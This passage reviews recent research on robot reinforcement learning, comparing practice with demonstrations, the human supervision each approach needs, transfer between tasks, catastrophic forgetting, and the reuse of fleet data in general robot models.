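Newer methods usually start from a stronger policy or practise a smaller part of the task. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot on four precise assembly tasks, such as driving a screw and plugging in an Ethernet cable. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) covers eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg and potting a pool ball. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) let a robot choose what to practise from eight tabletop tasks. Hausdörfer and colleagues had their robot practise only inserting one part into another.

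| Study | Demonstrations beforehand | Practice | What people did during practice | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RL Token* | 1–10 hours per task | 15 minutes to 5 hours per task | Judged, corrected and chose when the learner took over | 20% before, 65% after, on the screw task |
| Dong and colleagues | 10–40 recordings per task | 14–35 minutes per task | Corrected, and reset the scene on several tasks | 68% before, 100% after |
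| Fang and colleagues | 50 recordings per task | 6 hours for eight tasks in one run | Rescued the robot 30 times | 55% before, 71.9% after |
| Hausdörfer and colleagues | One recording per task | 2–2.5 hours per task | Stepped in when an automatic reset failed | 96%, against 55% for motion planning alone |

The practice times for *RL Token* and *EXPO-FT* don't include resets. The success rates come from different tasks and tests, so they don't show which method is better.

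### A small learner on a large model

Xu and colleagues freeze the VLA and train a much smaller network on a summary of what the VLA extracts from the camera images, so that training finishes in a few hours.

They first fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of the task. The VLA internally turns the images into a long list of vectors. An added network, the encoder, compresses that list into a single vector called the RL token, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the list from the token as closely as it can. Training reduces the rebuilding error, so the token has to keep as much of the VLA's information as it can hold. The small learner then benefits from the VLA's training without processing the whole list.

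Two small networks learn during practice: a critic and an actor, which chooses the movements. For three of the four tasks, each has just two layers of 256 units. The actor receives the RL token, the robot's own position and the movement *ã* that the VLA proposes. It outputs a revised movement *a* of ten commands, which lasts a fifth of a second. Its training minimises

−*Q*(*x*, *a*) + *β*‖*a* − *ã*‖²,

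where *x* is the token together with the robot's position, *Q* is the critic's estimate, and *β* sets the penalty for departing from the VLA's proposal. Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 0.1 for every millimetre that the plug moves to the left. With *β* at 0.05, the best revision is one millimetre, because beyond that the penalty grows faster than the gain. With *β* at 0.5, it is a tenth of a millimetre. In half of the training examples, the program hides the VLA's proposal from the actor, which might otherwise learn only to copy it.

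The method also gets about 7,500 examples from five minutes of practice. It stores overlapping sequences of ten commands, starting a new one at every other command, which gives 25 examples a second. It limits practice to the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of each task and leaves the rest to the VLA.

On the Ethernet task, half of the trained policy's insertions were faster than any demonstration. Before practice, the robot often approached the port, backed off and tried again. Afterwards, it pushed the connector in with one fluid motion, and if that failed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector slightly, which nobody had demonstrated. This is good evidence that practice can make a robot faster than its teachers, at least over a few seconds of a well-defined task.

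### What the minutes leave out

Dong and colleagues train the VLA itself along with a small network. For each decision, the VLA proposes eight movements, the small network edits each one, and the robot carries out whichever of the 16 original and edited movements the critic scores highest. After practice, each of the eight policies succeeded in all 30 of its test trials. These 240 successes make an average failure rate much above 1% unlikely, though the rate on any one task could still be nearly 10%. A policy that only imitated the human corrections averaged 22.1 successes out of 30, barely above the 20.5 it had before practice, so most of the improvement came from using the reward.

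Practice took 19.1 minutes per task on average, counting only the time when the robot was moving. At ten steps a second, the 20,000 steps of the longest run take 33 minutes, close to the reported 35. Resets and computation took additional time. In *RL Token*, an experiment that produced five minutes of data on the Ethernet task took about 40 minutes. With the same overhead, 19 minutes of data would take about two and a half hours, with a person watching throughout. Dong and colleagues also had to write a separate success test for each task, such as one that counts candy-coloured pixels.

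More robot time can replace some of that human attention. In a test on two tasks, the robot still reached 30 out of 30 without any corrections, but it needed substantially more practice. *Learning While Deploying* instead used human help to save robot time. Sixteen robots practised eight tasks for four hours, about 60 robot-hours, and people took over when necessary. On the four long tasks, such as brewing tea, the average score rose from 79% to 91%, with partial credit for each step. The phone packers, which received no corrections in their final stage, used about 410 robot-hours on a single task. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but corrections very likely explain part of the difference in robot time.

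### Practice that resets itself

Fang and colleagues observe that a robot able to reset any scene between attempts would already have much of the skill it is trying to learn. Their system, FIND, avoids the need for such a general reset skill by letting each attempt set up the next. Its eight tasks form four pairs in which each task undoes the other, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down.

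Before each attempt, a general vision-language model looks at the table and works out which tasks on a fixed list are possible. The program then picks one at random, weighting each task by one minus the robot's success rate over its last 20 attempts at it. If the possible tasks are opening the drawer, with a 95% success rate, and hanging up the mug, with a 30% success rate, the weights are 0.05 and 0.70, so the program picks the mug 93% of the time. After each attempt, the vision-language model compares before and after images to judge whether the robot succeeded. In a separate check on 100 pairs of images, the model agreed with the human labels every time.

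In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to intervene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it had left objects that were hard to separate, and in two an object was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, so the robot could not have run unattended overnight.

The improvement was also modest. Failures fell from 45% to about 28%, which is still far too high for unsupervised work. One likely reason for the small gain is that the practice was split among eight tasks, so each got only about 57 attempts in that run. A more basic limit is that the robot must be able to undo each task, as it can when stacking cubes but not when slicing an orange.

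Hausdörfer and colleagues scripted the reset instead. A person guides the arm by hand through the task once, including putting everything back. The robot replays this recording up to the moment of insertion, then moves at random 80% of the time and straight towards the goal otherwise. A safety rule pulls it back if it leaves a small sphere around the insertion point. Because the part's target position is known, the program can score each attempt from the arm's position. A small network, not a VLA, then learns the insertion from these attempts by offline reinforcement learning.

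In roughly equal time, the robot recorded three to five times as many episodes as operators did by teleoperation. For LEGO stacking, it recorded 500 in two and a half hours, while an experienced operator recorded 100. Hausdörfer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to manual resets. An operator's episode lasted about 24 seconds on average, so 100 episodes contain only about 40 minutes of movement. Operators also failed in 30 of the 100 LEGO episodes and 50 of the 100 fan-cover episodes.

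The robot and human datasets are similar in size, despite the difference in episode counts. The 500 robot episodes contain about 30,000 recorded moments and the 100 human ones about 33,000, because a human episode covers the whole task and a robot episode only the insertion. The robot's data is therefore concentrated on the part where policies fail. This made a large difference, since offline reinforcement learning gave a 30% success rate with the operator's LEGO data and 94% with the robot's own.

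Much of that benefit didn't depend on reinforcement learning. When the robot collected a new dataset by moving straight to the goal, with no random movements, a policy trained only to imitate that data succeeded 84% of the time. The approach also needs everything in the scene to stay exactly in place, with 3D-printed holders if necessary. That is easy to arrange for a fan cover on a production line, but much harder for a pile of laundry.

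### Starting where the robot fails

If a person has to set up every attempt, it makes sense to choose starting positions where the policy often fails. The failures of the policy from the previous section cluster in a quarter of the starting positions. Fifty attempts from that quarter would produce about 27 failures to learn from, compared with about seven from random positions.

Mulligan, the method that Ankile and colleagues built on this observation, works in rounds. The operator tests the current policy, then returns the objects to the starting positions from which it failed and collects new attempts, correcting the robot when it goes wrong. The remaining attempts start from the positions farthest from any tried so far, to look for new failures. If the robot drops a nut on the way to its peg, a correction shows only how to pick the nut up again, so the operator may also demonstrate the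 whole task correctly from the same starting position.

These extra demonstrations helped most at the beginning. On the task of putting a marker pen into a holder, they raised success after the first round from 14% to 38%, but after the second round the two versions were nearly equal, at 48% and 47%. By the end of the experiment, Mulligan was 34 percentage points ahead of ordinary human corrections on the marker task, 10 points ahead on the nut task and 16 points ahead on routing a cable. Not all of that lead came from better starting positions, because the winning version also used a critic to choose among possible movements.

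In Mulligan, an operator watched every attempt, and the robots completed 98% of 1,009 practice episodes with the operator's help. A business could therefore get useful work out of a robot that is still learning, as long as it pays someone to supervise. Mulligan makes each supervised hour more productive, but it doesn't reduce the number of people needed per robot.

### How many robots can one person look after?

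If a robot needs help *λ* times an hour and helping it takes *m* minutes each time, one person can look after at most 60/(*λm*) robots. Fang and colleagues report how many rescues they made but not how long each took, so the durations in this table are assumptions, as are the 40 seconds for resetting and judging each phone-packing attempt.

| Work | Human minutes per robot-hour | Most robots per person |
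|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, or practice that someone watches constantly | 60 | 1 |
| FIND, with three minutes per rescue | 15 | 4 |
| Phone packing, with 40 seconds per attempt | 13 | 4.5 |
| FIND, with one minute per rescue | 5 | 12 |

These are upper limits, because several robots can get stuck at once. If rescues take a minute on average and problems arise at random, a standard queueing calculation shows that 12 robots looked after by one person would be stopped about a fifth of the time. Eight robots would be stopped about 13% of the time. If the person has to be ready to hit a stop button within a second, even two robots may be too many to supervise.

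Short tasks need more human labour per robot-hour than long ones when a person has to reset the scene after each attempt. If an attempt takes ten seconds and the reset another ten, one person can keep only two robots busy. If the attempt takes three minutes and the reset still takes ten seconds, one person can keep 19 busy. However, with longer tasks, each hour of practice gives a robot fewer results to learn from.

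For the same amount of labour, practice beats teleoperation when

*N* × *v* > 1,

where *N* is the number of robots per person and *v* is the value of an hour of practice relative to an hour of demonstration. If only successes counted, AutoRT's figures would make *v* about one-sixteenth, so each person would have to look after more than 16 robots. A policy that is already fairly good can turn this around. In AgiBot's restocking test, three hours of practice with corrections did more than 80 hours of further demonstrations, so practice can win even with one person per robot. This is where the results from *RL Token*, EXPO-FT and Mulligan belong. They make supervised time more valuable without stretching one person across more robots.

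A better policy needs less help, which raises *N*, but it also fails less often. If the robots learn mainly from failures that a person corrects, each robot therefore produces proportionally less useful data. An operator who can make 20 corrections an hour will make 20 whether supervising two weak robots or 40 strong ones. Useful data can grow faster than human effort only if the robots also learn from attempts that nobody corrected, as the phone-packing robots did, and if people no longer have to reset and judge each attempt.

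### Do paying customers make the data almost free?

Commercial work seems to solve part of this problem. A robot that packs orders doesn't need anyone to unpack them, because the next order is already waiting. The customer pays for the work, which produces recordings as a by-product.

The best published figures come from *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), in which two partner companies describe using Physical Intelligence's models. One of them, Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and one person could in theory cover 28 robots. At that rate, a hundred robots would record 800 robot-hours in a single shift, as much as the entire QT-Opt dataset, with only about 29 hours of human intervention.

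Ultra doesn't define autonomy, however. If 96.4% is instead the share of orders packed without help, a robot that packs 150 orders an hour needs help with more than five of them. If each takes a minute, one person could cover only about 11 robots. The figure also comes from a single shift that the companies chose to show, and a typical shift may be worse. It doesn't include the cost of the robots, their installation or their repair. If customers' payments don't cover all of that, the company is still paying something for its data.

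A more serious limit is that deployment produces data only for tasks the robot can already do well enough to sell. FIND's policy, at 71.9%, would not meet that standard. For each new task, people first have to bring the robot's performance up to a usable level with demonstrations or supervised practice. The fleet can then take over the slow work of improving it, the stage at which further demonstrations help least.

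Robots also can't experiment much while filling customers' orders. The robot in *RL Token* discovered its wiggle by trying movements nobody had shown it, on a connector that didn't matter. In a warehouse, a failed experiment can crush somebody's parcel, and Ultra has a remote team that steps in to keep its orders correct. Deployment data will therefore contain mostly cautious, familiar behaviour. The gains that Ultra and its fellow partner Weave report came from models fine-tuned by imitation. They support collecting data at work, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is the best use for it.

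### The same job ten thousand times

Repetitive work does expose robots to rare problems, a kind of variety that a laboratory can't easily imitate because nobody would think to stage most of them in advance. Suppose two bags stuck together by a torn label turn up once in 10,000 orders. One robot handling 150 orders an hour would meet this problem about once every eight shifts, while 100 such robots would meet it 12 times in a single shift.

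Weave's experience suggests that commercial data make a robot better at the job they come from. Its robots fold laundry for customers in San Francisco, whose clothes vary in size and fabric. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to its model's pretraining data, human interventions per load fell by half and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. However, both companies measured the improvement on laundry folding, so we don't know whether the data help with other jobs.

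The variety also comes mostly from the objects. A folding robot sees thousands of different shirts, but usually on the same kind of table, with the same cameras and the same few movements. It therefore probably learns far less from the ten-thousandth load of laundry than from the first. *Learning While Deploying* argues that a large fleet will cover many tasks, places and users. Yet its training data included sessions in which people deliberately steered robots into failures, which suggests that ordinary operation did not produce enough of them.

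A company could get more variety by finding many kinds of customer, but each new kind of job would need its own demonstrations and supervised practice before the robot was good enough to sell. A growing fleet can therefore quickly reduce the effort needed to improve at an existing task, but adding a new task takes about as much effort as before unless practice on earlier tasks gives the robot a head start.

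## Does practice on some tasks improve performance on others?

If practice improves only the practised task, the robot time and human work required grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Packing phones took about 410 robot-hours and, by the earlier estimate, 109 hours of human work. At that rate, a thousand tasks would take 410,000 robot-hours and a full year of work by 55 people to reset scenes and judge attempts. If practising ten tasks made a robot better at a hundred, it would reduce both robot time and human work by nine-tenths.

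Researchers have found, mostly in simulation, that practising some tasks can improve a robot's performance on others. This happens mainly between tasks that need similar movements, and practising a single task can make a robot worse at others.

### One model, up to 144 tasks

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026). They started from π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA, and had it pick up household objects in the MolmoSpaces simulator. Each task is to lift one object in one domestic scene, such as a ladle in a particular room. They chose tasks on which π0.5 already succeeded about 30% of the time on average.

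The robot practised 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks in separate runs. Larger sets had more objects and more scenes, from two objects in two scenes each for 4 tasks to twelve objects in twelve scenes each for 144. In each of ten rounds, the robot attempted every task 20 times and then trained on the pooled results. It was then tested on the practised tasks, the practised objects in new scenes, and six objects not practised in any run: atomisers, bowls, forks, knives, remote controls and wine bottles.

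Korniak and colleagues compared three ways of using the attempts. Filtered fine-tuning trains π0.5 to imitate the successful ones. Best-of-32 leaves π0.5 unchanged and has a critic choose among 32 proposed movements at each decision. OGPO uses a critic to retrain the action expert.

All three methods improved performance on the practised tasks, but the two with a critic, OGPO and best-of-32, improved it much more. When the robot practised several tasks at once, OGPO finished 43 to 50 percentage points above filtered fine-tuning, and best-of-32 finished 15 to 21 points above.

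Performance on unpractised tasks depended on how many tasks the robot had practised. After practice on a single task, it did worse than the original π0.5 on the six new objects and gained little in new scenes. After practice on more tasks, the critic-based methods outperformed π0.5. Their largest gains were 58 percentage points for practised objects in new scenes and 39 for new objects, raising success to roughly 88% and 68%. Filtered fine-tuning transferred far less, and bowls were the only new object on which it gained substantially.

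This comparison is flawed because filtered fine-tuning changed the whole network, while OGPO changed only the action expert. In a separate test with 64 tasks, filtered fine-tuning lowered success on new objects by 10.6 points when it changed the whole network and by 2.2 points when it changed only the action expert. The choice of what to retrain therefore explains much of the forgetting, but not the gains from a critic, since neither version of filtered fine-tuning beat π0.5 on new objects.

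Part of the improvement may come from the robot adjusting to the simulator. The version of π0.5 in these tests is named after DROID, a collection of recordings from real arms, so practice in MolmoSpaces might help it adapt to simulated images and contacts. But this seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because filtered fine-tuning produced a much smaller gain with the same exposure to the simulator, and practice on one task made the robot worse at picking up new objects there.

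On the practised tasks, models that had practised only one task did slightly better on average than models that had practised several. Joint practice took less computation, though. With best-of-32, one run on 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer training updates than 16 separate runs to reach similar performance. Both approaches used the same number of attempts, so joint practice saved no robot time on those 16 tasks. It could save robot time only by improving performance on tasks the robot never practised.

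### New rooms and new objects

The main experiment added objects and scenes together, so Korniak and colleagues also varied them separately. In some runs the robot practised picking up a box in up to 16 scenes, and in others it practised with up to eight objects, in one scene each. Adding scenes helped most with new scenes, and adding objects helped most with new objects. But only adding objects raised OGPO above π0.5 on both tests, since after practice in 16 scenes it hardly beat π0.5 on new objects. Best-of-32 did worse than π0.5 on new objects after practice with one or four objects, but better after practice with eight.

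A new room mainly changes what the robot sees, while a new object can require a different grasp. Paid laundry folding repeats the same few movements, so recordings of it would probably do little to improve a robot's performance on other jobs.

Practice also transferred better between objects of similar shape. With a critic, practice on a spatula helped the robot pick up a knife more than practice on a box did, but filtered fine-tuning showed no such pattern. With best-of-32, most of the improvement on atomisers and wine bottles came only with the 144-task set, which added soap dispensers and salt and pepper shakers. Success rose from 29% to 42% on atomisers and from 24% to 44% on wine bottles. The robot seems to have learned grasps that suit upright containers rather than a general skill of picking things up.

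Wine bottles are also the clearest case of practice doing harm. OGPO succeeded on only 9% of attempts before the set included bottle-like objects and 12% afterwards. Both OGPO and filtered fine-tuning did far worse than the original π0.5. Both methods change the VLA itself, and this damaged a skill that best-of-32 left intact. OGPO still had the better average across the six objects, so an average can hide a serious loss. A company that retrains its robots this way would have to retest them on the objects they could already handle, including those they hadn't practised on.

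On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with more varied tasks, practice didn't improve performance on other tasks. Korniak and colleagues had the robot practise up to 64 LIBERO tasks and tested it on 25 others, many of which involved completely different set-ups, movements and goals. Filtered fine-tuning made the robot much worse at the unpractised tasks, and best-of-32 made it slightly worse. When the robot practised 64 tasks, best-of-32 barely improved its performance even on those. They didn't test OGPO on LIBERO. Transfer between such different tasks may require practice on thousands of them, but no result here shows that it would appear.

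### Why a critic might transfer better than copied successes

Choosing a good movement can be easier than producing one. Suppose that 30% of the movements π0.5 proposes for picking up a knife would work, and that each attempt depends on a single movement. A robot that picks at random between two proposals succeeds 30% of the time. Suppose a critic chooses instead, and picks the good movement 70% of the time when only one of the two is good. Both proposals are good 9% of the time and exactly one is good 42% of the time, so success rises to 9% + 0.7 × 42%, or about 38%. A critic trained only on practice with ladles and spatulas could plausibly judge knife grasps that well.

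The same calculation shows how narrow practice can reduce success. A critic trained only on boxes might pick the good knife grasp just 40% of the time, which would lower success to about 26%. Choosing among 32 proposals makes the gain or loss larger. This fits the finding that best-of-32 did worse than π0.5 after practice on one or four objects and better after practice on eight.

Copying successes, by contrast, makes the network more likely to repeat the movements that lifted ladles and boxes. It also changes how the network reaches for a knife, because the same parameters control both. The successful recordings contain no knife, so nothing in them corrects an unhelpful change.

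The critic also has more data to learn from, because it trains on failures as well as successes. It takes as input the average of the features that π0.5 computes from the images and the instruction, plus the arm's position and the proposed movement. If π0.5 represents a knife and a spatula similarly, the critic will tend to give similar scores to similar grasps of the two.

These explanations are plausible but only partly tested. Best-of-32 never changes π0.5, so its gains on new objects must come from the critic. Korniak and colleagues didn't measure separately how much the critic benefits from learning from failures and how much it benefits from only having to rank proposals. Training a critic without the failed attempts would help separate the two effects.

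Ranking is also limited because a critic can't choose a good movement that the VLA never proposes. In this study, π0.5 already succeeded fairly often at the tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether practice can help with a task that the robot always fails.

Reusing a critic from earlier practice also didn't greatly reduce the practice needed on new tasks. Korniak and colleagues took a critic trained on 64 tasks and continued training it on new ones, alongside a critic trained from scratch. The experienced critic began with a much higher success rate, but the new one caught up by the next round and then did better. They suggest that the experienced critic may have become less able to learn. A lead that lasts one round saves very little practice for a company that needs 95% success on each task. A VLA improved by OGPO might keep its lead for longer, but Korniak and colleagues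 didn't test that.

### Practice compared with demonstrations

Skills learned from demonstrations also transfer to new objects, so it matters whether skills learned through practice transfer better. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two in simulation in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* They trained OpenVLA to put an object on a plate, using 16 different objects and 16 table surfaces. One version copied 16,000 demonstrations produced by a motion-planning program, and adding more, up to 64,000, brought no further improvement. The other version started from 140 demonstrations and then practised with PPO.

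Liu and colleagues then changed one aspect of the task at a time. In the table, the number in brackets is the share of its original success rate that each version kept.

| What changed | Demonstrations | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 94% |
| Table surface | 72% (92%) | 84% (90%) |
| Wording of the instruction | 67% (86%) | 89% (95%) |
| Object to pick up | 45% (58%) | 71% (76%) |
| Arm's starting pose | 34% (43%) | 80% (85%) |
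| Object moved during the attempt | 29% (37%) | 75% (79%) |

With a new table surface, both versions kept about nine-tenths of their success, so Liu and colleagues judge them equal on visual changes. The practised version did clearly better with new objects, and its lead was much larger when the arm or the object was in an unexpected place. In example attempts, it tried again after a failed grasp, while the other version carried on as though it were holding the object. During practice, the arm also moved through a wider area and turned its gripper to more angles than in the demonstrations.

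This is good evidence that practice teaches recovery, but the demonstrations came from a motion planner, so they contained no fumbled movements and no corrections to copy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that planned demonstrations may lack the variety of human ones. All of the tests also involve moving one object onto another, so they show that the skill still works in new conditions but not that practicing it helps with a different skill.

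Variety among successful attempts may matter too. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) found that as VLAs practised, their attempts became more alike overall, but the successful ones became more varied. It recommends encouraging this variety, on the view that a robot with several working solutions copes better with new situations.

### Does practice erase other skills?

The loss on wine bottles is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks damages older abilities. Reinforcement learning may cause less of it than imitation. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared the two on three language-model tasks and one simulated robot task, with dozens of training settings for each method. At the same level of performance on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting was closely related to how far the model's output probabilities had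 moved from the original ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The earlier example of the shirt hem shows why the two methods differ. Practice raised the share of flicks from 30% to 63%, and the rest were drags. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.63 × ln(0.63/0.30) + 0.37 × ln(0.37/0.70) ≈ 0.23.

Now suppose people demonstrate a third technique, which the robot uses only 1% of the time, and copying them raises it to 63%. If the other techniques keep their relative shares, the divergence is about 2.2, nearly ten times as large. Demonstrations can teach a technique the robot almost never uses, while practice mostly shifts probability among things it already does. But training on the robot's own data is not enough to prevent forgetting, since filtered fine-tuning also copies the robot's own movements and still caused forgetting in MolmoSpaces.

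Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found even less forgetting when a VLA practised simulated LIBERO tasks one after another, without returning to earlier ones. They combined fresh attempts from the current policy with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each large matrix *W*₀ in the network fixed and learns only a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 32, the correction has about 262,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

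| LIBERO group | Gain on practised tasks | Average forgetting | Gain on unpractised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 24.3 points | 0.3 points | 5.6 points |
| Object | 37.6 points | 1.0 point | 5.8 points |
| Long tasks | 6.8 points | −2.4 points | 3.3 points |

The negative number means that earlier tasks improved as the robot practised later ones. Forgetting increased significantly when Hu and colleagues removed any one of the three ingredients: the large pretrained model, LoRA or reinforcement learning on fresh attempts.

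Practice helped a little with unpractised tasks here, unlike in the LIBERO test by Korniak and colleagues. The methods differed, and the unpractised tasks here were probably more closely related to the practised ones, since the tasks in each group differ mainly in one way. Even so, useful transfer is harder to achieve than avoiding forgetting. On the object group, the robot improved more than six times as much on practised tasks as on unpractised ones.

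Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained vision-language models on a sequence of recent tasks, chosen because the models knew little about them, and found that the models still forgot earlier tasks. Penalizing changes from the original model, a common safeguard, did not reduce the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. One likely reason is that the penalty measures changes in behaviour on the new task, while forgetting comes from changes on old tasks. These models answered questions and didn't control robots, but the result suggests that the encouraging findings may depend on practising tasks the model already partly knows.

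### Tests on real robots

The most direct test of transfer on physical robots is in *KinetIQ Ascend*, which the London-based robot maker Humanoid announced in mid-2026. In the test, a two-armed robot picks an item out of a cluttered container and hands it to a person. The robot first learned from teleoperated demonstrations with objects including bottles, snack cans and small soft bags, then practised for about three days with water bottles only.

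Success on bottles rose from 80% to 98%, and throughput rose by 85%. Throughput also rose by 40% on cans and 13% on bags, although the robot had practised with neither. Humanoid says the gain on bags was smaller because the robot already handled them well and because grasping a bag well takes a technique that bottles don't require. The larger gain on cans fits the simulated results, in which practice transferred best between objects of similar shape.

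Throughput doesn't show whether the robot got better at grasping the cans. On bottles, attempts became 35% shorter on average, which alone would raise throughput by about 54%. The higher success rate alone would raise it by about 22%. Much of the gain on cans could therefore come from faster movement.

Humanoid's result is more credible than one from an ordinary before-and-after test because the original policy controls about 10% of the attempts during practice, so both policies face the same conditions. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the original policy's reward rose just as much, so the gain came from a change in the surroundings and not from practice.

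Humanoid also found that the robot kept two abilities it had not practised. It still used whichever arm it was told to use. In another job, it practised only picking steel rings out of a bin but could still place them on a conveyor. Output for the whole job rose from 291 to 412 rings an hour. Practice had also made the robot reliable at 1.5 times its original speed, so it placed the rings faster too, though it had learned nothing new about placing them.

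Humanoid concludes that training on a single object improves picking in general. That seems to contradict the simulated finding that practice on one task harms performance on new objects. The most likely explanation is that people had already shown this robot how to pick cans and bags, and the task was otherwise the same. The result supports the narrower but useful claim that a company could demonstrate picking with twenty similar objects, have the robot practise with a few of them, and expect some improvement on the rest.

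Other tests on real robots are smaller or measure something else. *VLaRL* (2026) trained a small network in simulation to correct the movements of a frozen VLA, then tested it on a real arm with new objects. Success rose from 16 to 23 out of 40 when pushing blocks and from 22 to 25 out of 40 when stacking cups, but either gain could be due to chance. *RLDG* reports that a general model trained on recordings from reinforcement-learning specialists performed better under new conditions than the specialists did. This suggests that narrow specialists are unlikely to show much transfer, even when their data are useful.

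The large fleet studies don't show whether practice on some tasks improves performance on others. In *Learning While Deploying*, one model practised eight tasks and reached an average score of 95%, with varied products and shop layouts. Practising the tasks together evidently didn't prevent good performance, but the model was tested only on tasks it had practised. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested its policies on two robots that had supplied no training data, which shows transfer between robots rather than between tasks.

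### What a full test would take on hardware

The largest simulated run of filtered fine-tuning used 144 tasks, with 20 attempts per task in each of ten rounds, or 28,800 attempts. If each attempt took a minute, that would be 480 robot-hours, not counting resets. The critic-based methods were still improving after ten rounds, so Korniak and colleagues gave them 15, which makes 43,200 attempts and 720 robot-hours. If resetting and judging took 40 seconds per attempt, as assumed for phone packing, one person would need 12 full-time weeks to reset and judge all 43,200.

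A large company could do this. The 96 robots that packed phones could do 720 robot-hours of practice in under eight hours if they worked without pause. Setting up twelve objects in each of twelve scenes would be harder than finding the robot time, because a fleet in one building can't change rooms instantly as a simulator can. Korniak and colleagues also tested each policy with 32 attempts at each of 288 practised and unpractised tasks. Repeating this on real robots would take another 154 robot-hours per policy. Testing three methods with three training runs each would take almost 1,400 robot-hours.

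A real robot would also lack the simulator's exact rewards. If it relied on a reward model instead, the critic could transfer that model's mistakes from spatulas to knives as easily as it transfers good judgement. Choosing the best of 32 proposals would also be slow, since each decision took about half a second, 3.5 times as long as with a single proposal. Korniak and colleagues think eight proposals would probably suit a real robot better.

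A smaller experiment would answer much of this question. In simulation, the critic-based methods beat π0.5 on eight new objects after practice on eight others, each in one scene. The same practice with real objects on a table would take 1,600 attempts, and testing the new objects 32 times each before and after would take another 512. At a minute per attempt, that is about 35 robot-hours.

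## Does robots' own data make the general model better?

After a specialist has practised a task, a team can add its recorded attempts to the training data of a general model, along with the attempts that robots make whenever engineers test a new version. The general-model claim is that this combined data improves the model broadly, including on tasks that no robot has practised, and that the benefit grows as more of it is added.

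Two earlier projects tried something similar. In each cycle of Google DeepMind's RoboCat (2023), people demonstrated a new task 100 to 1,000 times, and a copy of the model was fine-tuned on those demonstrations. The copy then practised the task about 10,000 times on average, and the next version of RoboCat trained on both the demonstrations and the practice. Later versions learned unfamiliar tasks much more easily, but they had also trained on a wider range of tasks, so practice can't explain all of the improvement. In SOAR (2024), a vision-language model proposed tasks for a group of robot arms and judged the results. The arms recorded about 30,000 attempts, and training on such attempts improved the policy in the scenes where it had practised.

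The best evidence since then comes from π0.7, a general model that Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) found that robots' own data improved the model, but they showed this only for tasks that specialists had already practised.

### Good and bad attempts in one pool

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters and controls several kinds of robot. Its training data include demonstrations, open robot datasets, first-person video of people, and images and text from the web. They also include human interventions and many autonomous attempts, some from tests of earlier models and some from the practice of the π∗0.6 specialists. Ai and colleagues kept failures and clumsy demonstrations as well. They list these ingredients but not their proportions.

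Training on a mixture of good and bad behaviour can harm a network that receives only an instruction, such as "fold the shirt", because it will repeat bad movements as often as they occur in the data. Teams usually avoid this by filtering their data, which takes a lot of work and discards useful recordings.

Ai and colleagues label the recordings instead. When the robot works, the program fills in the labels of a very good attempt.

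| Label | What it records | Who or what supplies it | Setting when the robot works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of the whole attempt, to the nearest 500 steps | The recording itself | Shorter than about 85% of recorded attempts at the task |
| Quality | A score from 1 to 5 for the whole attempt | People | 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot made a mistake in this stretch | People | No mistake |

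Most of the robots take 50 steps a second, so 500 steps last ten seconds. A request to peel vegetables might specify a length of 8,000 steps, or 160 seconds, a quality of 5 and no mistakes. During training, the program hides all three of these labels in 15% of the examples, so the network also learns to act without them. As in RECAP, the program can then compare the network's predictions with and without the labels and exaggerate the difference.

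The shirt hem example from the explanation of RECAP shows what the labels add. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 attempts by an older policy, which flicked the hem 300 times, and 1,000 by a specialist, which flicked it 630 times. Both dragged the hem in their other attempts. A network that copies the pool without labels will flick 46.5% of the time, less often than the specialist's 63%. Now suppose that 80% of the flicks and 20% of the drags are labeled with a quality score of 5. That makes 744 flicks and 214 drags, so a network asked for quality 5 will flick 78% of the time, more often than the specialist, without any practice of its own.

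This depends on how closely the labels match the actions. A quality score covers a whole attempt, so a good flick in a messy fold gets a low score. If only 60% of the flicks and 40% of the drags had a score of 5, the network would flick 57% of the time, again less often than the specialist. RECAP's labels are more precise because they grade about one second of movement at a time. The mistake labels in π0.7 make up for some of the difference because they apply to stretches shorter than a whole attempt.

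π0.7 can also use an attempt that nobody has rated. In a quarter of its training examples, the network receives a subgoal image, which shows what the cameras should see a little later. For many of these examples, the image is simply a later frame of the same recording. An attempt that leaves the shirt in a heap is a failure at folding, but it is a correct example of how to reach that heap. SOAR relied on the same idea. When π0.7 works on a task, a separate image-generating model can draw the subgoal, for instance a drawer standing open.

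### Matching the specialists

π0.7 was not tuned for any one task, but it performed about as well as the π∗0.6 specialists on all four of their main tasks: T-shirts and shorts, button-up shirts, espresso and boxes. Its throughput was higher than theirs on button-up shirts and boxes. On other tasks, such as making a peanut butter sandwich and replacing a trash bag, it came close to specialists trained on demonstrations. This is a practical gain because a company can maintain one model instead of one for each job.

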